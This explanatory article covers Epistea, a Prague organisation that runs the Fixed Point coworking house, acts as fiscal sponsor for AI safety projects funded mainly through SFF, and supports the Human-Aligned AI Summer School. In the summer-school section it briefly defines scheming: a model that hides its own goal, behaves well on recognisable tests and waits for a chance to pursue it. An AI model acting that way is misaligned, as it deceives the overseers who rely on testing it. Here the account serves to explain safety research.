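Both seasons used Fixed Point, a five-floor house at Koperníkova 6 in Vinohrady, beside a park. The Prague community had shared a space in a teahouse since 2016, but that space was too small for the season. The new house had up to 50 desks, a common room for up to 60 people, two large kitchens, a small gym, a nap room and a garden. A guesthouse next door had ten beds in four bedrooms.

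Fixed Point takes its name from mathematics, where a fixed point of a function is a value that the function leaves unchanged. For example, the fixed point of "halve the number and add one" is 2, because half of 2 is 1, and adding one gives 2 again. An equilibrium in game theory is also a fixed point, since everyone's best response to what the others are doing is to carry on as before. Epistea chose the name because theorems about fixed points turn up in almost every field that people in the house worked on.

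By May 2023 Epistea was moving from subsidised desks to paid membership at 880 euros a month, with discounts for students and others who couldn't afford it. The price included lunch, snacks, meeting rooms and 24-hour access. Impact Hub, an ordinary coworking company, offers a fixed desk in Prague for 5,700 crowns a month before tax, about 245 euros at the exchange rate Fixed Point used. That price is undated and probably more recent than Fixed Point's. Even if twenty lunches are worth 200 euros, Fixed Point was still charging more than 400 euros extra for its other services and the company of its members.

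According to an undated price list from Fixed Point, a dormitory bed in the guesthouse cost 30 euros a night, and guests could normally stay for up to three weeks. At those prices, a three-week visit with a desk would have cost nearly 1,250 euros before travel, although discounts were available for both the bed and the desk. People between jobs are among those most likely to have three weeks free, and this is a lot of money for them.

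Fixed Point could have earned at most 44,000 euros a month from desks, with 50 members all paying the full price. It probably earned much less. If half of the 50 had paid half price, the income would have been 33,000 euros. With only 30 desks taken, all at full price, it would have been 26,400. Epistea based the fee on the monthly cost of running the house, so every discount left part of that cost for someone else to cover. Empty desks did too, if the calculation assumed a nearly full house. A season makes the cost harder to cover, because it fills the house for about three months while the rent is presumably due for twelve. This may help explain why Epistea was looking for long-term donors even as it introduced the fee.

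Coworking spaces outside Prague have the same problem. The organiser of Mox, a coworking and events space in San Francisco, called coworking spaces "bad businesses" and listed several similar ones that had failed or were failing. One reason given was that tenants seem to get most of the benefit. If two people meet over lunch and start a valuable project, the space still earns only their membership fees. This is a reasonable argument for funding such a space with donations, as long as those meetings do happen and lead to valuable projects.

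The published evidence of Fixed Point's benefits is mostly praise. One visitor from the 2022 season, who had since moved from place to place as a researcher, called it "by far, the best office space I've been to" and said the Czech organisers had given them nothing for writing this. They also recommended the park, the cheap restaurants, the coffee and a cheesecake café. Another called it a wonderful place to work and spend time. These comments suggest that people enjoyed being there, which matters for attracting people to a season, but they don't show that people did better work. Epistea wrote that people made crucial career decisions in the house, but gave no examples or numbers.

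Epistea announced that the house would be open for all of 2023. It isn't clear whether Fixed Point was still open in 2025 and 2026, or whether it had moved.

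## Hosting AI safety projects: fiscal sponsorship, events and funding

Epistea receives grants on behalf of small research groups, signs contracts with their staff, pays them and accounts for the money. Groups of three or four researchers seldom want to found a charity to do this themselves. In the grants that Epistea's main known donor has published, much more money has passed through Epistea to other people's projects than has gone to Epistea itself.

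### How fiscal sponsorship works

Suppose a donor offers two researchers $100,000 for a year-long project. Some money can only go to a charity. Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor for AI safety projects, gives the example of donor-advised funds, which are accounts people set up for charitable giving. The researchers could register their own charity, but Ashgro considers this too complex, expensive and slow for most small or temporary projects.

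Instead, the researchers make an agreement with an existing charity. The donor pays the charity, which holds the money, signs the contracts, pays salaries and expenses, keeps the books and files the returns. It must also check that the money is spent on charitable purposes. The researchers raise the funds, recruit their team and decide what to study. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* describes this division of work at a US charity that hosts several outside teams.

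Convergence Analysis charges about 7% of a project's spending, and Ashgro usually charges between 5% and 10% of a project's income. Epistea charges overhead fees too, but doesn't appear to have published its rate. At 7%, the two researchers would pay $7,000 and keep $93,000. If one of them earns $70,000 a year, the fee equals a tenth of that person's salary, or half a day of work a week. They gain from the arrangement if payroll, contracts and tax returns would have taken them longer than that.

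Small projects are less attractive to the host. At a 7% fee, a $30,000 grant earns it $2,100 but may need nearly as much paperwork as a grant ten times larger. Convergence Analysis only takes projects that spend at least $100,000 a year. Epistea has accepted a $30,000 grant. Taking grants that small helps people who are starting something but is probably not very profitable.

In 2023 Epistea said its EU base made it a good fit for projects in the EU. A Czech host can sign contracts under Czech law with researchers who live in Prague, and Epistea can help with their visas. An American charity could pay the same researchers but would first have to learn the local rules. Location can't be the only reason projects choose Epistea, though, because one of its largest clients, the AI Futures Project, is American.

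A host has some responsibility for how a project spends its money, but the research still belongs to the project, and donors generally judge it that way. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an effective altruist grantmaker that has since closed, gave $121,575 through Ashgro to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. In explaining the grant, *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) discusses the quality of his videos and how few he had made recently, and mentions Ashgro only as the administrator. Similarly, if a group that Epistea hosts publishes an important paper, Epistea will mainly have contributed by giving the researchers more time to write it.

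Epistea's duty as host to check spending is a little awkward for the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS), because Kulveit leads ACS and also founded Epistea. Kotíková, not Kulveit, took charge of the revived Epistea, but a donor to ACS could still reasonably ask who approves the group's expenses.

### The projects that used Epistea

Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn provides most of the money for the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends. SFF names the charity due to receive each grant, so its lists show which projects used Epistea. The table below combines figures from SFF (2023), its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The 2023 column covers the second half of that year and includes Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with Tallinn as its largest funder.

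| Recommended grants through Epistea | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | $243,500 | $64,000 | $706,000 |
| PIBBSS | $186,000 | – | – |
| AI Futures Project | – | $505,000 | – |
| Sentinel | – | $131,000 | – |
| Simplex | – | $74,000 | – |
| Live Theory | – | – | $128,000 |
| Amplifying AI Safety | – | – | $30,000 |
| **Total for hosted projects** | **$429,500** | **$774,000** | **$864,000** |
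| Epistea's own general support | $229,000 | – | – |

Of these projects, PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) runs research and fellowships in AI safety. The AI Futures Project forecasts AI development and is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in 2025. Sentinel's forecasters watch for early signs of global catastrophes, and Simplex studies what neural networks represent internally. Live Theory looks at how AI could change the way people do theoretical research.

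ACS studies systems in which many people, institutions and AI programs affect each other. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit wrote with several co-authors, argues that states and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed. If most of its revenue came from companies that run on AI, it would have less reason to do so, and people could slowly lose influence even if no AI system rebelled against them.

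Much depends on whether people can keep political power after institutions stop needing their work. Norway gets a large share of its revenue from oil and still serves its citizens well, but it was a democracy long before it found the oil. If the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, people could end up worse off even if alignment research succeeds for every individual AI system.

### How the 2025 grants worked

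In 2025, SFF recommended $864,000 for the three projects at Epistea, including $376,000 in matching pledges, which SFF had introduced that year. ACS would receive $1.50 for each dollar it raised from other donors, up to $306,000, so it needed to raise $204,000 by the end of December 2025 to claim the full amount. Live Theory would receive $1 for each dollar it raised by the same date, up to $70,000.

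It isn't clear how much the two groups raised. If they raised nothing, the three projects would have received $488,000. If both raised just enough to claim their full pledges, the total would have been $1,138,000, including $274,000 from the outside donors. At a 7% fee, Epistea would have earned about $34,000 in the first case and $80,000 in the second.

Projects could choose to take part of their money as a pledge, and the algorithm that divided the funds gave a boost to those that did. A project could therefore increase its possible grant by accepting less certainty, which makes sense for a group with loyal donors but is riskier for one that has just promised a new researcher a year's salary.

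The recommendation for ACS was eleven times larger in 2025 than in 2024, but this is limited evidence that its reputation changed, because a single recommender can greatly affect the amount. SFF asks a group of recommenders to estimate how useful successive amounts of money would be to each project, and Tallinn decides how much weight to give each recommender. As a simplified example, suppose two recommenders have $100,000 each to allocate. If one thinks ACS is the best project available and gives it everything, ACS gets $100,000 even if the other gives it nothing. A project that both rank third may get nothing.

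SFF says it designed the system to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. In 2025, $689,000 of the $706,000 for ACS came from the "Freedom Track", a panel of three people. The panel recommended about $14 million in total, while SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million. With different panellists or a smaller budget, ACS might have received much less for the same research. Epistea therefore can't predict its fees very well, even if its clients keep doing good work.

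The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also estimates that the recommenders would have given $190,000 more to one project at Epistea, probably ACS, if they had had another $15 million to distribute. This suggests that they thought the project could use more money than it received.

### Incubator or temporary home

By 2025, PIBBSS and the AI Futures Project no longer needed Epistea to receive their SFF grants. SFF recommended $1,014,000 for PIBBSS through its own organisation, Principles of Intelligence, although all but $20,000 of that was a matching pledge. It recommended $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, also through the project's own organisation. Sentinel may have gone from having a host to being one within a year. The 2025 list shows a charity called Sentinel Research, which may be the same organisation, as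 the host of another project, the Open Memetics Institute.

This may be only weak evidence that Epistea incubates projects until they can manage alone. The two largest did grow, but ACS grew even faster between 2024 and 2025 while staying at Epistea, and SFF's total recommendations rose from about $19 million to $34 million over the same period. The publicity around *AI 2027* presumably helped the AI Futures Project more than its choice of host did.

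The order of events also counts against the idea. An incubator helps people before donors are willing to fund them, as the Czech Association for Effective Altruism did, while a fiscal sponsor usually becomes useful once a donor wants to pay. Epistea may also have advised these projects or taught them how to run operations, but it hasn't published an account of doing so. The grants show only that the projects used Epistea's services for a while, which is a good use of a fiscal sponsor.

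Most of Epistea's clients could probably have found another host. In the 2025 list, Ashgro was to receive all or part of eight grants, and several American charities hosted other projects. Epistea is harder to replace for a group like ACS, which works in Prague and can also use its help with events and visas. A fair measure of Epistea's value would be the time or money each client saved compared with using its next-best host, which only the clients can really judge.

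### The Human-Aligned AI Summer School

Epistea listed the Human-Aligned AI Summer School (HAAISS) among the projects it supported in 2023. The school is a four-day course in Prague on technical AI alignment. It began in 2018, before Epistea existed. Epistea's organisers struggled to combine the 2019 school with their own workshop. Later schools took place in August 2022 and in July of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

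The format is close to an ordinary academic summer school. A commenter on *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, a participant's summary of talks at the first school, contrasted the school with the AI Safety Camp, which was also due to take place in Prague that year. Camp participants had a lot of time for their own research and very little structured programme, while the school offered talks, coffee breaks and social events. Four days at the school are therefore unlikely to produce papers. They are more likely to help participants decide which problem to work on or whom to work with.

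The organisers want PhD students, machine learning researchers and talented students, and assume that they already understand current methods. In 2022, according to *prg.ai newsletter #25*, a bulletin on AI in Prague, they also invited applications from evolutionary biologists, behavioural economists and researchers in statistical mechanics who were interested in alignment. This resembles the thinking behind PIBBSS, whose name refers to both biological and social systems.

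The programme has changed with the field, but some of ACS's questions keep returning. The Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2024) covered what an AI system should be aligned to when several people have a stake in it and many AI systems interact. Suppose a buyer and a seller each send an AI agent to negotiate a price. Even if each agent is perfectly loyal to its owner, the two may waste hours bluffing or reach a deal that harms a third person, so training them to be more loyal wouldn't solve the problem.

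The speakers in 2025 came from universities, companies and nonprofits. The Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2025) listed Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (remotely), Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, and Kulveit. In late June, about four weeks before the start, the school still had room for more participants and some money to support them. The organisers said they had accepted a very strong group so far and particularly wanted technical people who were new to alignment. These people probably have the most to learn from the school, but they are also the hardest to reach through alignment forums.

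The Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2026) planned to focus its sixth edition, from 13 to 16 July 2026, on the classic arguments for AI risk and how they had held up after a decade of evidence. Two of these arguments concern what happens inside a system during training. "Mesa-optimization" means that training produces a model with a goal of its own, which may differ from the one its developers rewarded. "Scheming" means that a model hides such a goal and behaves well until it has a chance to pursue it. If developers test a model only in situations it recognises as tests, a scheming model and an honest one could get the same score, so researchers also try to understand how models work internally.

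Another planned topic was whether capable AI systems come to represent the world in similar ways. For example, if two models trained on different data form similar internal concepts of a lie, a tool that detects lying in one might also work in the other. Researchers could also study a small model and apply what they learn to larger ones. Similar concepts would make models easier to inspect but would not make them trustworthy, because a model can have a clear concept of lying and still lie.

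Gajdova and Kulveit, who had advertised EXP together the year before, posted the call for the 2026 school with Tomáš Gavenčiak and Vojta Kovařík. None of the four was on Epistea's staff list in 2023, which fits Epistea's description of the school as a project it supported rather than ran. However, it isn't clear how much of the work on each edition Epistea did.

As with the 2017 CFAR workshop, counting the participants who now work on AI safety wouldn't show how much the school changed what they do. The organisers could learn more by comparing the later careers of good applicants who couldn't come with those of similar people who attended.

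### Who pays for Epistea

Epistea can't use money for ACS or Live Theory to fill a gap in its own budget, and can spend only its fees, its other earnings and grants made to Epistea itself. In May 2023 Epistea said it had no institutional funding and relied on project funding and overhead fees, which it called "not ideal". Lightspeed Grants then awarded it $229,000 for general support, in instalments of $40,000 and $189,000.

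That was a large improvement, but SFF's lists for 2024 and 2025 contain no general support for Epistea. It may have come close in 2024. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) includes $80,000, apparently for Epistea itself, that depended on SFF having another $10 million to distribute. Across the three years in the table, SFF and Lightspeed Grants recommended about nine times as much for projects at Epistea as for Epistea itself.

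Fees from these grants probably couldn't pay for the team Epistea had in 2023. At 7%, the $774,000 recommended in 2024 would have brought in about $54,000, which is less than $11,000 each for Kotíková and four other full-time staff, before paying any contractors. Epistea could earn more from its clients' other donors, from events and from Fixed Point, and its team may have shrunk since 2023. But it would need to host several million dollars in grants a year to support the 2023 team on fees alone.

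It also depends heavily on a few people. ACS accounted for 82% of the money recommended through Epistea in 2025, and every grant in the table came from Tallinn. Hosting several projects protects Epistea if one fails or leaves, but not if their shared donor gives less.

That could happen for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Tallinn and some other major funders had much of their wealth tied to AI. If the value of AI companies collapsed, several donors might have to cut their grants at once. One person Chen consulted thought this might not matter much, because money for AI safety would also be less valuable then. Even if that is right, Epistea would still have to pay rent and salaries.

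Smaller grantmakers have had trouble too. LTFF paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, averaging about $37,000. Many recipients would find a grant that size too small to justify founding a charity. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fund had less than $1 million left in July 2023, about a month's spending at its recent rate, and had put many grants on hold. It recovered, but the Transformative AI Fund has now replaced it (EA Funds, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*). Judging by its name, the new fund may suit ACS better than it suits a workshop on group rationality.

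Tallinn, at least, was still giving in 2026 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in that year's round and announce its recommendations in the autumn. It isn't clear whether any of that money will go to Epistea or the projects it hosts.
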